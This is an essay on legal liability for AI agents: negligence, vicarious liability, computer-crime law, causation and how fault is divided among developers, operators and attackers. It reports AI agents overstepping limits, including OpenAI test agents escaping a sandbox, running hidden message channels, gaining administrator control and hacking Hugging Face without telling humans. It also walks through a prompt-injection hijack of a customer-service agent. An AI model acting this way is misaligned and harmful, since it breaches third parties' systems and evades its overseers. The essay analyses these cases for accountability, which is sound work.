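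An agent operator's duty of care is easier to establish than that of a developer whose customer turns out to be a thief, because the reasoning in *Dittman* applies to sending an agent onto the internet at least as well as to collecting data. The logistics company whose agent broke into a supplier's website would probably owe the supplier a duty of care even if the two had never done business, because the company's own tool did the damage.

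### Careless tasks, access and supervision

In a negligence claim, the supplier would point to the logistics company's decisions. The company set a Friday deadline but never told the agent to stop and report back if the website refused its request. It let the agent run code against any site, although a short list of approved sites would have been enough. Nobody received an alert when the agent stopped requesting pages and started probing for flaws. Closing these gaps would have cost little, so the Hand formula would support the supplier's claim if the break-in was foreseeable.

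An operator's best defence is that it could not have foreseen the harm, though this defence has been weaker since the Hugging Face attack. What a small firm should know still depends largely on what the developer told it. An operator that ignored a warning in the developer's documentation was careless. If the developer saw such behaviour in testing and did not disclose it, a court has more reason to blame the developer. The contract between the operator and the developer may also decide who finally pays.

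Many operators rely on human approval as a safeguard, and a court should look at how it worked in practice. An employee who approves 400 actions a day and spends five seconds on each has supervised the agent for little more than half an hour. Approval is a better safeguard if it covers only actions that are hard to undo, such as sending files outside the company, making payments or changing a password.

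The economic loss rule may protect even a careless operator from liability if the claimant has lost only money and has no contract with the operator. Such claimants therefore have good reason to look for other legal grounds for a claim.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for the wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. The employer can be liable even for acts it has forbidden. In 1862 an English court upheld a verdict against a London bus company whose driver had pulled across the road to block a rival's bus. The company had forbidden its drivers to do this, but the driver was still doing the company's work. If the same rule covered AI agents, the logistics company would be liable for the break-in, because the agent was trying to get the delivery schedule the company had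 asked for.

The main argument for extending the rule is that replacing a clerk with an agent should not reduce what a firm owes the people it harms. Otherwise, firms could limit their liability by automating their riskiest work. If the rule were extended, claimants would also not have to argue over which precaution a reasonable operator would have taken.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong committed by another person, and the legal objection to applying it to operators is that an AI agent is not a person. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected. A legislature could remove that obstacle with a short statute, but judges are unlikely to do so on their own.

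A practical objection to treating operators like employers is that courts would lack a standard for judging agents. They would have to compare the agent with a reasonable employee, but an agent can probe thousands of websites overnight, which no employee could do, and may fall for a trick that no employee would. Operators can also argue that they have less control than employers, since they cannot retrain a model they rent. This is less convincing, because employers cannot change how their staff think either. They choose people, instruct them and limit their access, and an operator can do all of that with an agent.

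### Computer-crime statutes and the question of intent

Computer-crime statutes avoid the economic loss rule because they expressly let the owner of a system claim some of its costs. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act covers the cost of checking whether an intruder altered or damaged anything, but the claimant must prove that the defendant acted "knowingly and without permission". The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar requirement but gives victims no right to sue.

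When an employee breaks into a rival's server to help the company, a court can often treat the employee's knowledge as the company's own. An agent's logs may contain something that looks like knowledge, such as a note that the plan amounts to hacking. But if the agent is only an instrument, a court has no established way to attribute that note to the operator, so the claimant has to find a person in the company who knew.

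Wilful blindness sometimes takes the place of knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court used the term for defendants who believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. An operator that receives an alert that its agent is attacking a stranger and lets it continue has actual knowledge. An operator that never reads its logs is usually just careless, unless it avoided them because it suspected they would show an attack.

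| Route | What the claimant must prove about the operator | Where it works best | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It was careless about the task, access or supervision | The operator ignored warning signs | Economic loss rule |
| Vicarious liability | Its agent did something that would be a wrong if an employee did it | A careful operator's agent strayed | The law does not treat an agent as a person |
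| Computer-crime statute | It knew of or intended the access | The operator let the agent continue after an alert | Proving a person's state of mind |

Claimants under these statutes must also prove that the access was unauthorised, and an agent can have the user's permission without the website owner's. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under both the federal and the Californian statute. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store while the case continued. She found that the shoppers had given permission but Amazon had not, and that Amazon was therefore likely to win.

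The federal appeals court soon put the order on hold, and its August 2026 ruling concerned only that interim order. The dispute also does little to settle the question of intent. Perplexity designed Comet to shop for its users, and Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, so it could hardly deny knowing what its agent was doing, whereas the logistics company had no such notice.

### Rules against blaming the AI

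In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave the customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

California has since written that answer into law with AB 316, which has been in force since January 2026 and applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a post on a blog about AI incidents, the statute rules out the defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". That defence is therefore unavailable to operators and developers alike.

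Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another company was at fault. The logistics company could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone, but it could still argue that no reasonable operator would have expected a scheduling agent to do such a thing. AB 316 also does not establish any part of the claim, so a claimant under a computer-crime statute still has to prove knowledge.

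English law reaches a similar position without a statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges and lawyers, published a draft statement on liability for AI harms in January 2026. It concluded that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable, and that nobody can be vicariously liable for it. Claimants must use ordinary rules such as negligence against the people and companies involved. The taskforce's statements do not bind courts but can influence them. A High Court judge adopted the reasoning of its 2019 statement on cryptoassets within weeks of its publication.

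Even companies with excellent lawyers face some legal uncertainty. Anthropic warned in September 2026 that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

### A hijacked customer-service agent

Suppose a mobile phone company uses an agent to answer customers' e-mails. The agent can look up any of 300,000 accounts, issue refunds and change the e-mail address on an account. A fraudster e-mails a complaint about a bill and attaches a document with an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to change the e-mail addresses on a list of 2,000 accounts. The agent does so overnight. The fraudster resets the passwords, reads the customers' details and uses some of those details to get into bank accounts.

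The technique, called *prompt injection*, works because a model receives its operator's instructions, the customer's message and the attached document as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate it. A developer is therefore not obviously careless if its model can sometimes be fooled, but an operator that knows this must plan for it.

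A rough calculation shows why the operator cannot leave the problem to the developer. Suppose the model obeys a hidden instruction once in every hundred attempts, and a fraudster sends 500 e-mails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If the developer cuts the model's failure rate to one in a thousand, the chance is still 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. But if the agent can open only the account of the customer who is logged in, a successful attack gives the fraudster control of only his own account.

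| Precaution | Effect in the example | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent to the logged-in customer's account | The fraudster reaches only his own account | Operator |
| Confirm a new e-mail address through the old one | The real customers can refuse the change | Operator |
| Pause the agent after an unusual number of changes | Perhaps 20 accounts are lost instead of 2,000 | Operator |
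| Log what the agent read and did | Investigators can find the e-mail and identify the victims | Operator, if the developer's product records enough |
| Train the model to disregard instructions in documents | Fewer attempts succeed | Developer |
| Repair flaws that let outside text override the operator's limits | The operator's limits hold | Developer |

The phone company would probably bear most of the loss here. It gave an agent that reads strangers' e-mails the power to change every account, and let it make 2,000 changes in one night without review. Hackers used a similar method on Meta's support assistant in April 2026, so the phone company could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. Poor logs would make its position worse. It could not show whether the model or its own settings had failed, and it might have to notify all 300,000 customers because it could not tell which accounts the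 agent had opened.

The developer's share of the responsibility grows if the operator set sensible limits and the product failed to enforce them. In 2025 researchers found that a single crafted e-mail could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's internal files without any employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, which its customers could not have done. Nobody is known to have exploited it, but if a thief had, the customers' best argument would have been that they used the product as Microsoft intended.

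The EU's AI Act calls operators deployers. Those using *high-risk* systems, such as ones that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. These duties don't cover an ordinary customer-service agent, however much access it has. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for most high-risk uses until December 2027.

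The Act also leaves a gap when outsiders hijack an agent. For high-risk systems, the provider must make the system resist such manipulation, while the deployer's main duty is to use it as instructed. A deployer might follow every instruction and still give the agent far more access than it needs. The Act does not give victims a right to compensation either, and the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The phone company's customers would rely mainly on the GDPR, under which the company would have to prove that its security was appropriate.

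### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, no one had hijacked the AI, and OpenAI was both its developer and its operator. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it used only internally. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tests ran in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and the company's other systems. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do. The agents still had access to an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool that stores software components for programmers.

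Most of the detailed timeline comes from a lawsuit that a non-profit later brought against OpenAI. Bot Mutiny explains that the lawsuit's account draws heavily on OpenAI's own report. Agents began leaving each other messages in Artifactory. By 26 May they had used a flaw in the tool to reach the internet, and on 26 June they took administrator control of it. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The agents then quickly built a new message board.

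On 10 and 11 July, agents looking for data that would improve their test scores used leaked credentials to ask Hugging Face for access to private datasets. They then uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers reveal confidential information, including more credentials. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level control across several clusters of machines. About 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to the complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

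The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face got in touch (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from another safety group. According to the passages the complaint cites, some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical", and none of them tried to tell a human. If the agents had been employees, this would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew what was happening. Because they are software, evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew matters most.

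The case for vicarious liability would be strong if the law allowed it, since the agents, like the London bus driver, used forbidden means to pursue the task they had been given. The negligence case is also strong. By July OpenAI knew that its agents had compromised part of its own infrastructure, and it restarted the tests after two days. Its technical report explains how its production guardrails would have detected the attack. Blocking the agents' hacking would have spoiled a test of hacking, but the same guardrails could have run without blocking anything and alerted an employee.

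*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had e-mailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, expects the report to be a central exhibit in any lawsuit. It supports a negligence claim more directly than a computer-crime claim, because a warning about poor monitoring does not show that anyone knew agents were inside another company's servers.

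OpenAI can answer that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, that nobody had seen an attack like this before, and that society benefits when developers test dangerous abilities before release. The last point is a reason to run such tests, but also to contain them more tightly than ordinary work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also examines the effect of setting hard tasks "without a safe exit". The logistics company made the same mistake on a much smaller scale.

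The attack was not isolated. According to Stanciuc, California alleges that OpenAI told the state's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Agents also reached the software package repository RubyGems and Australian government websites, and OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

Anthropic has had incidents too. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites news reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and that another got past a paywall to Georgia's vote-count data. Neither incident approached the Hugging Face attack in scale. In both, as in the hijacking of Meta's assistant, the same company was developer and operator, so it cannot blame anyone else for careless operation or an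 opaque model.

### The lawsuits

Three civil suits followed in San Francisco Superior Court within two months. All use California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices.

| Filed in 2026 | Claimant | Defendant | Legal theory | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based partly on the state's computer-crime statute | Injunction and legal fees |
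| 12 November | Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Injunction |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Public nuisance and unfair competition | Injunction, surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation |

LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access to Hugging Face "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended, and it also relies on AB 316. LASST needs the allegation about employees and officers because AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents but does not prove that anyone knew.

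LASST must also show that the attack harmed the group itself. Its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. In 2023 California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had diverted staff time to oppose an insurer's policy. But the association was defending its own members against that policy, and a court might see LASST's briefings as ordinary advocacy. OpenAI told reporters that the attack was serious but that the suit was "completely without merit".

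The November suit by advocacy groups is much broader. The groups argue that the five companies cannot control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm, and they quote the companies' executives warning of catastrophe. The incidents at the start of the complaint all involve OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so the claim could be harder to sustain against Google, Meta and SpaceX unless the groups can prove comparable incidents involving those companies' models.

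California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been investigating since August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. His complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Its main allegation is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta does not need to prove an injury of his own, and his claim about misleading statements does not depend on who knew about the break-in.

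A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. California courts have interpreted the term broadly. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. Judges elsewhere have been more cautious, and OpenAI will probably argue that an attack on one company's servers does not interfere with a public right.

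Any penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. The total is only $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents counts once, but it could be far larger if the court counts each misleading statement that reached the public. In a 2022 case over the marketing of medical implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, at $1,250 a violation.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the state was singling the company out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. He cited reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had since strengthened. This argument may help OpenAI with the public, but it is risky in court. If every laboratory had identified the danger, it was foreseeable, and under Judge Hand's tugboat ruling a whole industry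 can be careless.

No court appears to have ruled on any of the three suits as of early December 2026. None of the suits would compensate Hugging Face, even if the claimants won everything they asked for. Private claimants cannot obtain damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and civil penalties go to public funds. The attack prompted federal bills, but none has become law.

Hugging Face is not a party to these cases and does not appear to have brought its own. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, called it the obvious potential plaintiff and said there were "structural reasons" for its inaction, but he did not explain them in the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes from WIRED. Hugging Face may not want to sue OpenAI, a leading model developer, because its business is hosting other developers' models, or the two companies may have settled privately. It still has time to sue, since the deadline for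 a civil claim is generally three years under California's computer-crime statute and two under the federal one. If it did, OpenAI could ask the court to reduce the award, citing the leaked credentials and the weakness that let a malicious dataset expose Hugging Face's servers.

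## How causation and percentage shares are decided

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it could easily prove what caused the damage, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents did it. Most breached firms would have a harder time. In their cases, a thief picked the target, could have used another model or none at all, and often got in partly because the firm had not taken a security precaution. Before a court divides the loss, it has to decide whether the developer's or operator's carelessness made a difference and, if it did, whether the thief's crime still ends their responsibility.

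### Uplift

Whether a developer's carelessness caused a breach depends largely on uplift, which is how much the model added to what the attacker could otherwise have done. The attacker's alternatives are those available on the day of the attack, including rival models, open-weight models, tools from criminal forums and their own skill. A model a year ahead of its rivals can add a great deal, but it may add almost nothing once they catch up.

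The amount of work a model did in an attack is a poor measure of how much it added to what the attacker could already do. Anthropic estimated that Claude did most of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign, but a state-sponsored group presumably has hackers who could have broken into some of the same targets more slowly. By contrast, Anthropic's August 2025 report described a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write working encryption without Claude. A victim of that ransomware could argue causation much more easily than a victim of the espionage campaign, and could quote Anthropic's own assessment in court.

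Uplift can also come from scale, which the law handles awkwardly. Suppose a thief could rob five firms a month by hand and robs 20 with a model. The model accounts for 15 of the 20 thefts, so each victim has a 75% chance of being among the 15. If the thief could have robbed 12 firms by hand, the model still accounts for eight thefts, but each victim's chance of being among them is 40%. Civil courts require causation to be more likely than not, so on the second set of figures alone all 20 victims would lose.

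Courts have decided similar questions about guns. In 2017 a former airman, Devin Kelley, killed more than two dozen people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. If the Air Force had reported his domestic violence conviction, as it should have, he would have failed the background checks when he bought his guns. He might still have bought one from a private seller, who doesn't have to run a check. But the judge found it "more likely than not" that proper reporting would have deterred him, according to CBN's *Air Force Mostly at Fault in 2017 Massacre at a Texas Church*. A developer that says the thief would have switched models is making much the same argument as the government made about other guns, and a court could reject it on the evidence. The developer's argument is stronger, though, because switching models takes minutes.

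The claimant must also show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the loss, a requirement Ramakrishnan calls tortious-aspect causation. Suppose the developer's only mistake was to leave a flagged account open for two weeks. If the thief copied the hospital's records on the first day, before any careful company would have acted, the delay did not cause the loss.

The hospital must prove both that prompt monitoring would have cut this thief off in time and that a thief without the model would have failed. If experts put the first chance at 80% and the second at 70%, and the two are independent, there is a 56% chance that monitoring would have prevented the theft, and the hospital has proved causation. If the second figure is 60%, the combined chance is 48% and the hospital loses, even though each step was more likely than not. Judges do not tell jurors to multiply, so a real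 jury might well find for the hospital in both cases.

### When courts relax the proof

Weil thinks the opacity of AI models will often make causation impossible to prove, because nobody can show that one more safety test would have changed what a model did. He sees this as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. For example, if a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded a warning.

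The causation rule most generous to plaintiffs comes from *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). Staff at a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, made her ill. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the carelessness caused it. Under that rule, a developer that ignored a flagged account could not defeat a claim merely by pointing out that the attacker might have succeeded anyway.

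California's supreme court went further in 1970, after a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor a warning sign. It made the motel prove that its failures had not caused the deaths. In 1980 the same court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, sue several manufacturers without knowing which one had made the pills, and each company paid according to its share of the market. That approach would work badly for AI. The manufacturers had all sold the same drug, whereas one model may have strong safeguards and another none, so a developer's market share is a poor measure of whether it was careless.

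These cases all involved death or disease, and the judges relied on strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency after an attack on critical infrastructure, but a company that has lost only money may get less. The EU's new product liability directive will let courts presume causation in favour of individuals who show that the link is likely, when a case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult.

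### Whether the attacker's crime breaks the chain

A *superseding cause* is a later event that ends an earlier careless party's responsibility. Deliberate crimes are the standard example, but section 449 of the Second Restatement makes a large exception: if the likelihood of a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, that crime does not end the defendant's liability. Without this exception, a security guard who fell asleep on duty could escape liability for a burglary because the burglar acted deliberately.

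An Indiana court reasoned the same way about a gun dealer whose customer committed murder. The dealer had broken a statute restricting gun sales, and the court refused to treat the killing as a superseding cause because the statute was meant to prevent exactly that risk.

In cyberattack cases, most arguments that the attacker's crime breaks the chain of causation fail, because the crime is the risk the defendant should have guarded against. A hospital should guard its records because thieves want them, and an operator should limit its agent's access because outsiders hide instructions in documents. If a court accepts that a developer should watch for criminal customers, the same reasoning covers theft by one of them. The crime can still break the chain if it is unrelated to the carelessness. For example, a developer that failed to test whether its model helps with biological weapons would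 not be liable for that failure when a thief used the model to steal passwords.

Courts also have less reason than they once did to find that an intervening act broke the chain of causation. When a defendant paid either everything or nothing, releasing it was sometimes the only way to avoid an unfair result. Now a jury can assign the criminal a large percentage of the fault instead. In an autonomous incident there is no criminal, so the defendant could argue only that the agent's own conduct broke the chain. In California, AB 316 prevents it from relying on the agent's autonomy.

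### Who holds the evidence

Most of the evidence that would settle these questions is in the hands of companies that may have to pay.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who controls it | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of requests to the model | What the attacker asked for, what the model supplied, when monitors flagged the account | Developer | Routine deletion, and no logs at all for a downloaded model |
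| Tests before release | How much uplift the developer expected, and what it knew | Developer | The developer may never have run them |
| Agent logs | What the agent read, which tools it used, whether anyone saw an alert | Operator | Too little detail |
| Server images and network records | How the intruder got in, and whether a missing control would have stopped him | Breached firm | Staff may erase them while rebuilding systems |
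| The attacker's own computers | Which models and tools he used, and how skilled he was | Police | Available only after an arrest |

The 2026 incidents show how much victims depend on disclosure. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face breach that its agents had also hijacked a German wiki to exchange messages and leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026), a security newsletter, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. The report appeared four months later. Kierans and colleagues see this kind of opacity as an obstacle to establishing liability, and want developers to document their testing and safety decisions in a standard way.

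A US claimant can usually demand the other side's documents only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, but it may need those documents to write a convincing complaint. It should therefore write to the developer and operator immediately after the breach and ask them to preserve their logs. A federal judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company that lost them, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. Routine deletion before anybody threatened a lawsuit would not normally be penalised in this way.

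The breached firm also has to disclose its own records. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its 2019 data breach, rejecting the bank's argument that the report was protected legal work. Such a report may help prove which model the attacker used, but it may also show that the firm ignored the flaw the attacker exploited for months. Since 1973, English courts have been able to order a company that innocently became involved in a wrong to identify the wrongdoer, so a breached firm could seek an order for a developer to name a customer without accusing the developer of anything.

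### Turning fault into percentages

For a long time most US courts awarded nothing to a claimant whose own carelessness had contributed to the loss, and four states and the District of Columbia still generally follow that rule. The other states use *comparative fault*, which reduces the award by the claimant's percentage of the blame. About ten of them do this no matter how high the percentage is. Most of the rest award nothing if the claimant's share reaches 50% or, in some states, if it exceeds 50%.

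A separate rule decides who covers for a defendant that cannot pay. Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share, so the claimant loses the share of an attacker that cannot pay. Under *joint and several liability*, the claimant can collect the whole award from any defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares. The apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* was drafted because nearly every state had adopted comparative fault. The volume, published in 2000, offers five alternative sets of rules because the states disagreed so much about joint and several liability.

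California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, has a mixed system. Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, limits a careless defendant to its own share of non-economic harm, such as distress. Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits* explains that this limit generally does not protect a defendant who caused the harm on purpose. Joint and several liability still applies to economic harm, such as the bills after a data breach.

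English courts hold each party that caused the same damage liable for all of it and let those parties claim contributions from one another. A claimant's carelessness reduces the award, but no fixed percentage of fault bars the claim. The GDPR also makes every company responsible for unlawfully handling someone's data liable for that person's whole loss. This rule would cover a hospital and perhaps its agent's operator, but probably not a developer whose model the thief had merely used.

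### Whether the criminal gets a share

US states also disagree about whether the jury should assign the attacker a percentage of the fault. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have refused to let a careless defendant reduce its liability by pointing to a crime that it had a duty to prevent or that was a foreseeable result of its carelessness. Some scholars add that carelessness and deliberate harm are too different to compare sensibly.

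Indiana takes the opposite view, and its leading case resembles many data breaches. In 2005 Joseph Pryor robbed and murdered James Santelli in an Indianapolis motel. According to the state supreme court's 2013 ruling in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, published on FindLaw, the motel's owner had hired Pryor a month earlier without asking about his criminal record and had given him a master keycard. Pryor left the job after two days, but nobody cancelled the card. The card was like a contractor's password that still works after the contract ends, although nobody proved that Pryor used it to enter the room.

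The jury set damages at $2.07 million and assigned 97% of the fault to Pryor, 2% to the owner and 1% to Santelli. Santelli's estate would have received $41,400, the owner's 2% share. The trial judge found the percentages contrary to the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial to reset them, and the supreme court agreed.

The estate also asked the court to adopt section 14 of the Restatement's apportionment volume. Under that section, a defendant liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The criminal stays on the verdict form, but the defendant no longer has an incentive to blame him. Indiana's court refused, mainly because the legislature had abolished joint and several liability in most cases. State law also gave careless defendants no right to claim contributions from each other, so the owner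 could not have recovered Pryor's share from Pryor. Courts in Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota have likewise held that such defendants owe only their own shares. Utah's supreme court has also ruled that juries must count deliberate wrongs when dividing fault, according to Midpage's *Graves v. North Eastern Services*.

Section 14 would suit claims against breached firms, because their duty under *Dittman* is to protect people's data from thieves. It is less clear that the section would apply to developers, whose duty to strangers is unsettled, though it might apply to one that kept serving a customer after identifying him as a criminal.

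### What juries and judges have done

No court has divided the loss from an AI-enabled cyberattack, so the best guide is the law on negligent security, in which victims of violent crime sue the owner of the place where it happened. The shares of responsibility in these cases have varied greatly.

| Case | Criminal's share | Careless defendant's share | Victim's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Santelli* (Indiana), murder in a motel | 97% | 2% | 1% |
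| *Blazovic* (New Jersey), assault outside a restaurant | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| *Holcombe* (Texas), Sutherland Springs church shooting | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| *Martin* (Georgia), beating near an amusement park | 8%, split among four men | 92% | 0% |
| *Carmichael* (Georgia), shooting in a pharmacy car park | 0%, gunman never identified | 95% | 5% |

Several of these figures come with caveats. Justia's *Blazovic v. Andrich* reports that appeal judges made the even split after the jury had left the attackers out. A judge decided the church case without a jury, and Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Government Faces Massive Civil Liability for Sutherland Springs Mass Shooting* (2022) contrasts the result with the survivors' suit against the shop that sold the gun, a claim that a federal statute barred. Justia's *Martin v. Six Flags Over Georgia II, L.P* reports that Georgia's supreme court ordered a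 new trial on the shares but not on the park's liability.

The $45 million pharmacy verdict survived on appeal (Law360's *How Ga. Hopes To Leash Injury Suits And Litigation Funders*). But according to BCLP's *Georgia Supreme Court Takes Aim at Premises Liability and Apportionment*, Georgia's supreme court doubted that a jury could logically blame a landowner for failing to stop an attacker and then find the attacker blameless. The same problem will arise after most cyberattacks, because investigators seldom identify the thief and jurors may find it easier to blame a company in the courtroom than an unknown person abroad.

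Hawkins Parnell & Young, a law firm that defends property owners, found no pattern in how Georgia juries divided blame (*Apportionment Verdicts*, 2017). One jury had given a woman more of the blame than the man who raped her. Georgia's legislature responded to verdicts against businesses with a 2025 law that requires juries to assign the criminal a reasonable share. If a jury does not, the judge must order a new trial. The law presumes that a share smaller than the careless defendants' share is unreasonable (American Tort Reform Association's *Comprehensive Tort Reform*). It covers property owners and their security contractors, not data breaches, but lawmakers could write a similar presumption for cyberattacks.

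Claimants also adapt to these rules by choosing whom to sue. Georgia's statute once provided for division of damages only in suits against "more than one person", according to Justia's *2018 Georgia Code* (2018). The state's supreme court read those words literally in 2021, so a claimant could sue one wealthy defendant alone and prevent it from shifting any of the blame to absent parties. The legislature closed that gap in 2022.

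### Dividing a $10 million loss

Suppose a thief uses a commercial model to take over an operator's agent, then breaks into a firm through that agent. The firm loses $10 million and sues the model's developer and the agent's operator. The jury assigns 50% of the blame to the attacker, 10% to the developer, 15% to the operator and 25% to the firm, which had left an old password active. The attacker cannot be found. The figures are illustrative. The four results below follow from the same findings of fact.

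| Rule | Developer pays | Operator pays | Firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, attacker counted | $1 million | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Attacker left out | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Attacker left out, and claimants barred at 50% | Nothing | Nothing | $10 million |
| Joint and several liability, attacker counted | $3 million | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |

Under several liability, the firm bears its own 25% and the attacker's 50%. If the jury leaves the attacker out, each company's percentage doubles. This helps the firm unless its own share reaches 50% in a state that bars recovery at that level. Kansas and Tennessee both have that rule and precedents for leaving the criminal out, so a firm there might prefer the jury to count the attacker. It would then be 25% at fault and could collect $2.5 million instead of nothing. If the jury had moved one point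 of fault from the firm to the operator, making their shares 24% and 16%, the firm's share without the attacker would be 48%, and it would recover $5.2 million.

Under joint and several liability, the firm bears its own $2.5 million, but the developer and operator must also cover the attacker's $5 million. The table assumes that they split the resulting $7.5 million in proportion to their fault, 10 to 15. If the operator is bankrupt, the developer pays all $7.5 million despite being only 10% at fault, which is why many legislatures have restricted the rule. Some states instead spread an uncollectable share over everyone at fault, including the claimant. The developer, operator and firm then bear $2 million, $3 million and $5 million, the same as if the attacker were left out, but the firm's fault stays at 25%, so the cut-off never applies.

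The calculation differs for downstream victims because they did nothing wrong. Suppose the firm's patients lose $10 million and the shares are the same. Under several liability, they can collect $5 million from the three companies and must bear the attacker's half themselves. Section 14 would make the breached firm pay $7.5 million, its own 25% plus the attacker's 50%, because it had a duty to protect them from this specific crime. The other two companies would pay the remaining $2.5 million, so the patients would recover everything.

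### Which division prevents the most loss

These rules are meant to prevent breaches as well as compensate for them. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi argued that the law should aim to minimise the total of accident losses and the cost of avoiding them. Where possible, it should place a loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. In 1980 Shavell showed that when both the injurer and the victim can take precautions, a rule that makes one side careful may give the other no reason to take care.

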